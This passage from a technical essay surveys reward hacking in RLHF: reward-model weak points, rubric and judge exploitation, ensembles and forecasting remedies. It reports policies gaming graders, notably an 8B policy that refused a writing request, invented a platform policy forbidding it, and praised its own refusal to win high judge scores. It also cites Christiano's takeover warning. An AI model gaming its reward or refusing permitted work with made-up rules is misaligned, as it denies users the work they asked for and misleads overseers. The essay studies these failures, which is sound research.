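A network can have such weak points even when it seems perfect. In one experiment the essay describes, a network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million random points. But the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most directions, so it misclassified some points on the spheres, none of which were in the random sample. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't guarantee that it has no weak points.

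The usual defense is adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for harmful changes during training and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed this as choosing the weights that minimize the average of

max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes δ of size at most ε,

where x is an image, y is its correct label and ε limits how much the attacker may change. When they attacked a network trained this way to read handwritten digits, small changes did little. Larger ones looked meaningful to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7.

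Guy Gaziv and colleagues also tested people. They trained networks to resist image changes of up to size 10, then searched for changes of up to size 30 that would fool the networks. For comparison, two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. These changes also altered what people saw, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. To that extent, the networks' categories had come to match human ones, including their weak points.

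This bears on a 2018 argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected training on human labels to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, meaning odd inputs that a powerful intelligence could find and exploit. He didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cautiously takes the results with human subjects as a sign that Christiano may be right.

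This defense is hard to extend from pictures to goals. Adversarial training on images assumes that a small change never alters the correct label, so the algorithm can supply the labels itself. But changing one word can make a medical answer dangerous, so someone has to judge the new answer. A reader of the essay pointed out that the method requires a limit on what the attacker can do, and it's hard to set one for a superintelligence that can rearrange the world. The reader added that if people can be fooled too, their labels may contain the same kind of error.

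### Whether the network learned the concept at all

A policy's discovery of an output that a reward model overrates has at least three possible explanations. The reward model may never have learned the concept. It may have learned the concept but produce a score that reflects it poorly. Or every learned score, however good, may contain errors that an unlimited search would find.

The first explanation fits some reward models well, such as those whose scores a formula based on length can nearly replace, because they haven't learned much about good answers. The explanation fits others badly, such as the summarization model that almost always detected when someone had swapped the roles of the people in a summary. The scaling results of Gao and colleagues also suggest that how well it fits is a matter of degree, since larger reward models withstood more optimization.

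*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct test, a small version of Soares's challenge that uses words instead of faces. The test scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a possible reply to a question. Because this covers every one-token reply, it finds the true maximum among them.

The highest-scoring answers looked like ones a person might give. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama, by the same developer with the same preference data, gave them to versions of "Freedom". Earlier work by some of the same researchers used approximate searches for longer replies, some of more than nine tokens, and found similar patterns. Those replies are still very short, and a search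 over whole essays would cover far more possible texts, with more chances to find a strange one that scores highly.

But the two answers differ, even though the comparisons were the same. Christian and colleagues found the same split across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, while those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. The underlying language models already had these leanings before preference training.

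The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed as training went on. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing a third of the way through and never closed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but both still differed from a third family, Qwen.

This is a real case of what Yudkowsky described in his smile recognizer argument, where labeled examples fit several categories and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Here the bias came from human text and favored love or freedom, which people do value, rather than something alien. That counts against the idea that networks trained on labels miss human concepts altogether. It also means that what a reward model scores as good doesn't depend only on the people who rated the answers.

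Christian and colleagues compared two language models by treating the difference between their log-probabilities, ln q − ln p, as a reward that would turn one into the other. The tokens that maximized this reward were often junk that neither model would ever produce. If a token's probability is 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other, the difference is 9.2, while a token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 gets only 0.9. They fixed this by multiplying the difference by the average of the two probabilities, which gives more weight to tokens the models are likely to produce. The junk token's value drops close to zero, and the other token's value becomes about 0.32. With this correction, the top word for turning Gemma into Llama was "Freedom", and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting symbol.

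### Knowledge that the score leaves out

A reward model's last step turns thousands of internal numbers into one score, so it can easily lose information. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, found answers of opposite quality that a reward model scored similarly, or even in the wrong order, although its internal representations clearly separated them.

They tried to recover the lost information during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and the researchers measured how similar the reward model's internal representations of them were. They then replaced the raw scores r with adjusted scores s that minimize

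Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)² + μ Σ Kᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of answers, Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of a pair, between 0 and 1, and μ sets how much similarity counts. The first part keeps each score near its original value, and the second pulls the scores of similar answers together. If two answers have identical representations but scores of 1 and 0, then at μ = 1 the adjusted scores are 0.67 and 0.33. An answer unlike any of the others keeps its score.

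Policies trained on the adjusted scores did better on all three chat benchmarks, by up to 6.3 percentage points on one and 8.3 on another. Pulling every score toward the average helped little, so the gain didn't come just from making the scores less extreme. Measuring similarity by the scores themselves also helped little. Using the policy's internal representations helped somewhat, but less than using the reward model's. When Li and colleagues shuffled the representations among the answers, the policy did worse than with ordinary training.

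This is good evidence that the network contains useful information about preferences that its score leaves out. But other language models judged the benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect those models' biases. The benchmark results also don't show whether the adjusted scores would be more reliable than the original scores at large KL distances, which is what matters for overoptimization.

Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, also found such information in ordinary language models and traced it to a small share of the neurons. Some of these neurons predict how well the answer in progress will turn out, and others track changes in that prediction from step to step. A policy with such signals may carry information about whether its answer is right even when the reward model can't detect this.

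If people could read a reward model's features, they might be able to tell what its scores are based on. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model with readable features around a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal numbers down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for a single idea, so a developer could check whether a high score came from correctness or from a confident tone.

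Relying more on a network's internal knowledge has a drawback, however, because the representations that carry a language model's knowledge of what people mean also carry its leanings. Christian and colleagues examined one set of reward models trained with a method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons. The method could plausibly be responsible, but they say it would take more targeted experiments to show whether it was.

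### Unlimited search

The claim that no learned score is safe to maximize with unlimited search is the hardest to test, since every experiment is limited. Gans's example shows what a safe score would require. As λ approaches zero, the policy settles on the highest-scoring output, so only the quality of that output matters. The result could therefore be good even if the score ranked thousands of ordinary answers badly, or disastrous even if the score had a near-perfect record.

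A complete search can check the top-scoring answer when replies are short, but there are far too many possible essays or plans to search them all. The experiment with the two spheres shows how little random testing reveals about the untested ones. Larger reward models and more data postponed the decline, but the benefit of data grew very slowly, and no trend in the scaling results indicates that the errors eventually disappear.

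People might also fail this test. Gaziv's altered photographs changed human judgments, though the alterations were much smaller than the usual difference between two pictures. A search with enough power over what people see could probably find situations that they would wrongly approve of. If human judgment fails under unlimited search, then a network's failure under it is little evidence about whether the network has learned a human concept. It is more useful to ask how much search a score can withstand and how much a given policy will apply.

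Of the three explanations, the idea that scores leave out information the networks represent has the best direct support for current language models. Missing concepts explain some of the cruder failures. The argument about unlimited search is a sound reason not to trust any learned score as the only goal of a very powerful optimizer, but it can't explain why a summarizer fails at one level of optimization and not another.

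### Where optimists and pessimists disagree now

Optimists can point out, as Grace argued, that the worry about a missing piece has faded. Language models acquire concepts that nobody defined, larger reward models withstand more optimization pressure, and adversarial training can bring a network's categories closer to human ones. The search for a high score can also be limited. A policy that starts from human text and moves only moderately from it can be very useful, and a penalty for moving too far often improves the result.

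Pessimists reply that developers won't stay at a moderate distance, because people want AI systems to do things that no human has done. Developers would then have to loosen the penalty and rely entirely on the score. They also doubt that a good recognizer would be enough, since a policy can represent what people want and still do what its training rewarded.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, recently warned about this last problem. In 2018 he was the more hopeful of the two about making networks robust. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

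Christiano's warning is consistent with his 2018 guess, which was about whether a network can classify altered images correctly, given enough capacity and data. The warning is about what policies learn to do when training rewards them for a score. Even if networks recognize good outcomes more and more reliably, as an optimist might expect, Christiano could still be right about the danger if graders improve more slowly than the policies that learn to exploit them.

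## Rewards from language-model judges, written principles and fresh labels

Developers have tried to improve graders by changing different parts of the hybrid. A judge model grades by a written criterion instead of a standard learned from raters' choices. Fresh labels let developers update the reward instead of leaving it fixed. Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty make training less reliant on any single score. Some of these changes remove a source of failure, but others replace it with another, as when a rubric avoids a reward model's errors but has gaps of its own.

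### How a written criterion becomes a number

Judge models write text, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The simplest solution is to ask the judge for a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), judges rated each answer from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, if a judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is 7.4.

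A rubric needs one more step. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, which another language model often writes. A criterion has a positive weight if a good answer should meet it, and a negative weight if a good answer should not. The judge decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. A program then computes

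reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria not met) / (sum of all weights),

ignoring the minus signs.

Suppose a rubric for the question about South Africa's president gives a weight of 5 to mentioning Cyril Ramaphosa, 2 to noting that the answer may be out of date, and −3 to naming anyone else. GPT-4's answer earns (5 + 2 + 3)/10 = 1, and "Jacob Zuma" earns 0. An answer that lists every president since 1994 and says it may be out of date earns 7/10. If the rubric's author had forgotten the negative criterion, that answer would earn 7/7.

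The judge's knowledge of language helps it interpret each criterion sensibly, but the training algorithm still optimizes for a higher final score, just as it would with a reward model.

### Written principles in training

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) brought written principles into training, using the same fixed list for every task. In the first stage, a language model criticized and revised its own answers in light of a principle, then learned to imitate the revisions. In the second, a language model picked which of two answers better fitted a principle. Engineers trained a reward model on these choices and on people's choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

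The principles therefore replaced the raters on questions of harm, but training still used a reward model, and policies could still overoptimize against it. Bai and colleagues reported that policies trained for too long could become overly harsh or add the same reassuring phrases to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. The explanations should help a model judge cases that no rule covers, but they don't change what the training algorithm does with a ranking once it has become a reward.

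Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy trained on an AI system's feedback is optimizing that system's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

### Does ordinary language remove the literal genie?

Byrnes expects literal-genie failures to return partly because programmers write reward functions in code. In the comments on his essay, a reader asked about judge models and Constitutional AI, where people write the specification in ordinary language. The reader thought this fixed the literal-genie problem just as well as using a language model as the agent does, and expected it to fail only when the policy was so much smarter than the judge that it could find loopholes the judge couldn't detect.

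Byrnes replied that Constitutional AI has the same problem he had described in RLHF, where strong optimization finds outputs that a learned classifier overrates. The reader found this plausible but compared the judge to a person's ability to recognize spiders. A toy spider on a string can fool someone, but the ability is still useful because real spiders rarely try hard to fool people. A judge with weak points could likewise be useful if little optimization went into exploiting them.

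Both have a point. A language model is unlikely to misread "mentions the current president" the way a badly written program might, so ordinary language does reduce misreading. It doesn't remove structural literalness, because whatever the judge accepts still shapes the policy. The spider comparison fits a judge that occasionally checks finished work, but it is a poor fit for one that supplies the reward, because every training step then favors anything that fools the judge.

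The reader's condition, that the policy must be much smarter than the judge, is one that experiments can test.

### A small model that fooled larger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their gold judge. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before scoring.

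Every policy trained against a score-only judge eventually overoptimized, including those trained against the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. Giving that judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies still overoptimized. A KL penalty didn't prevent overoptimization either.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold judge, with a sharp rise after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, and the researchers then read the policies' outputs.

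In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. A model built on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then added a line announcing the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

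The gold judge gave these refusals high scores even though its instructions already included rules against such tricks. Several attempts to strengthen those rules failed. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy ahead of Gemini 2.5.

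An 8-billion-parameter policy can fool a much larger judge without being more capable, because training samples a huge number of outputs and reinforces the ones the judge rewards. Policies built on two other models did less well on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

The experiment also shows that a gold score can be badly misleading. Judges trained without the gold judge's written reasoning led to ordinary overoptimization, which was visible in the gold score. With judges trained to imitate that reasoning, the gold score rose along with the proxy score, probably because these judges shared more of the gold judge's blind spots.

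### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results.

At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met, and measured how many of them all three panel members rejected:

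| Questions | Training judge | Rejected early in training | Rejected late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 39% | 65% |
| Science | Weak | 63% | 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28% | No upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy was by the end mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

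The judges made much the same kinds of mistakes throughout. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something the answer only implied, or left out, as stated. In 29%, the judge gave credit for an answer that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

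Using a better judge doesn't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. After the policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred it on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

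The rubrics' weighting may explain this, because about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was for checking whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, and they didn't train on rebalanced rubrics.

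Two other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the policy can't exploit the same badly worded criterion each time. However, this doesn't add missing criteria.

*Rubric Dropout* measures gaming by how much the training judge's score rises relative to a stronger judge's, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide this gap. This holds if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. But a bias toward length adds more as answers get longer, so a stronger judge that shares it could hide the gaming.

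### Which biases a policy discovers

A judge's bias can harm training only if the policy happens to produce answers that trigger it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to study when this happens. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout.

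The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight settings, with four biases on each of two datasets. The policy exploited the bias in six settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They suspect that the feature in the other two was too rare for the policy to find in time.

Policies learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then strengthened both together. Exploitation began at step 116 in the instruction-following dataset, where the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers, but at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones. The pattern rests on only six cases, but it fits the result for length, which spread easily because good answers are often long.

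Bias in the judge could substantially lower the policy's performance. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unmodified judge, and 36.1 after training with a judge biased toward self-praise. A developer who stopped at step 400 might have missed a slow-starting bias.

### What fresh labels should add

Retraining a reward model on new comparisons leaves the source of its content alone but stops the policy from exploiting the same errors indefinitely. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this should help. Their experiments gave a gold score of d(α − β ln d) after one round, where d is the square root of the KL distance. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each round adds

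(d/k)·(α − β ln(d/k)).

Adding up k rounds gives

d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

so relabeling raises the gold score by β·d·ln k.

With the made-up coefficients used earlier, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score in a single round peaks at 1.48, at 55 nats, where d is about 7.4. Covering the same d in four rounds adds 0.2 × 7.4 × ln 4, or about 2.05, for a total of 3.53. Each extra round adds less than the one before, from 1.02 for the second to 0.43 for the fourth.

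The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, although a policy that has already improved probably has less left to gain. It also assumes that d adds up from round to round. It can't hold for very large k, because each round then becomes very short, and the formula is least reliable close to a round's starting point. In the example, each of the four rounds covers only 3.4 nats.

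The experiment by Wolf and colleagues supports relabeling, but mainly for policies that restart from the original model each round. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, and in the experiment those policies never recovered. This wasn't a fair test of the formula, because their first round had gone far past the peak before any relabeling. The result does suggest that relabeling has to happen before a policy gets that far.

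Gao and colleagues also note that relabeling doesn't help with the ordinary noise reflected in α. Nor does it correct rater error.

### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

Fresh labels are expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep a reward model up to date without them. Their example of the problem is a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, and its training collapsed.

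R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal states as well as its answers. A small added network picks out useful information from these states and mixes it into the reward model's representation of the answer. At first the score depends only on the original representation. That representation's share then falls to a minimum of 60% or 70%, depending on the policy.

After each policy update, R2M retrains the added network and the scoring layer and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term spreads the scores apart when they become too similar.

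With a Llama policy of 8 billion parameters, the reward model's accuracy on a held-out preference test rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The policy's win rate on a chat benchmark was 38.2%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary training, and its answers were slightly shorter. Retraining only the scoring layer, without the internal states, gave a win rate of 31.8%. Replacing the states with random noise gave 26.4%, so the states carry useful information.

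But R2M is trained on its own scores. If it gives an apologetic answer the highest score, that answer becomes the winner in the next comparison, and training can strengthen the mistake. Huang and colleagues did find that exploitative answers differ from normal ones inside the policy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, exploitative answers averaged 0.67 with one another but only 0.45 with normal answers. This difference could help a reward model separate the two groups, but it would need outside labels to identify which group is bad. The researchers don't report that R2M fixed the apology problem.

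A policy's internal information can also be used as a warning instead of a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. As a policy learns the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. This measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, both the measure and the panel's scores stopped improving partway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising.

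That makes it an easy-to-obtain signal for when to stop. It might stop being useful for this if developers trained the policy to raise it, since training would then optimize it as another proxy.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If they learned from similar comparisons but differ in their random starting points, they should mostly agree on ordinary answers and disagree on strange ones. Training can use this disagreement as a warning, for example by replacing the score with

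average score − c × (variance of the scores),

where c sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose five reward models give an ordinary answer scores of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, and a strange one scores of −1, 0, 2, 2.5 and 3. The strange answer has a higher average (1.3 versus 1) but also a much higher variance (2.36 versus 0.004). Subtracting c times the variance from the average, with c = 0.5, lowers the strange answer's score to 0.12 and barely changes the ordinary one's. A still more cautious rule uses the lowest of the five scores.

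*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested both rules with a gold model. With best-of-n, the rules almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when the members differed only in later training. Even the better ensembles didn't eliminate exploitation, because all their members shared some errors.

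An ensemble can detect only errors that its members don't share. Together, the two proxies in the rent-seeking experiment might have caught the invented details, which mainly one of them encouraged, but probably not the unnecessary length, which both rewarded.

### Forecasting what an edit will do

When a developer edits a reward model to stop it overrating headings, the policy may use fewer headings, or it may find something else to exploit. Developers normally learn which only after an expensive training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict the outcome before that run.

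The developer samples about 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. For each feature, such as the number of headings, the forecast is

change in feature ≈ κ × average covariance of the feature with (new score − old score),

where the covariance is taken separately for each prompt and κ reflects how far training moves the policy. If the answers with more headings are the ones whose scores went up, headings should become more common. Suppose two answers have ten headings and gain 0.2, while two others have none and gain nothing. The covariance is 0.5, so headings should increase. If the answers with headings are also longer, length should increase too, even if nobody meant to reward it.

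To test this, the researchers made eight edited versions of a reward model and one placebo, which went through the same retraining but kept its old preferences. They fixed their forecasts beforehand, then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each of these nine models, for a total of 54 runs. They left two of the eight edits out of the main analysis because the policies' answers grew uncontrollably.

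For the other six, the method predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and explained 82% of the variation in their size after 200 steps. A rival method that used only the drop in score from deleting each feature explained 50%. The difference came almost entirely from length, where the rival method explained 7% and the covariance 84%. When the researchers replaced the reward model with one trained on more data, the forecasts still explained 66% of the change.

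In one of their measurements, deleting headings and bold text from an answer lowered its score by 0.17 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting both lowered it by 0.49. Either kind of formatting alone therefore kept most of the score that formatting added, so a policy penalized for using one kind could largely make up for it by using the other.

Forecasting quality was harder. Over the first 30 steps, the method accurately ranked the edits by how they changed unbacked reward, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end of the 200 steps, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. Most of the edits that had looked best early on were now among the worst, so a short trial run would also have misled developers.

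The reversal was strongest after edits that lowered the reward for headings. Those policies moved further from their starting point, and the original forecast no longer applied to them. When the researchers replaced the whole reward model with a better one, the order stayed the same. They recommend tracking KL distance and recomputing the forecast during training.

The runs also showed that real training does not match the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula implies that a penalty four times as strong should shrink the final response to an edit by about 75%, but it shrank by 47%.

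### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it has been shown to do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge | Greatly reduces unearned credit on rubrics | Criteria missing from the rubric |
| A judge that reasons first | Raises the gold judge's scores | Tricks that fool both judges |
| Fresh labels | Reduce overoptimization over several rounds | The raters' own mistakes |
| R2M | Improves accuracy and benchmark results without new labels | No outside check on its verdicts |
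| Ensembles | Reduce overoptimization, especially with best-of-n | Errors that all members share |
| Forecasts | Predict which features will change | The long-run effect on quality |

The remedies differ most in whether they add new information about what people want. Ensembles and R2M make better use of what reward models have already learned, so they can't correct a mistake that is present throughout it. Fresh labels add new judgments of the policy's latest behavior, so they are the most direct remedy for model error. A written criterion can also correct rater error. It can require a true answer even where raters prefer a confident one, but this works only if the judge can tell whether the answer is true.

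No experiment here compares all of these remedies on the same policy, and most of the experiments used another model to measure success. gpt-oss-120b gave the refusals very high scores, so a rising gold score is weak evidence that a remedy worked unless people have also read the outputs.
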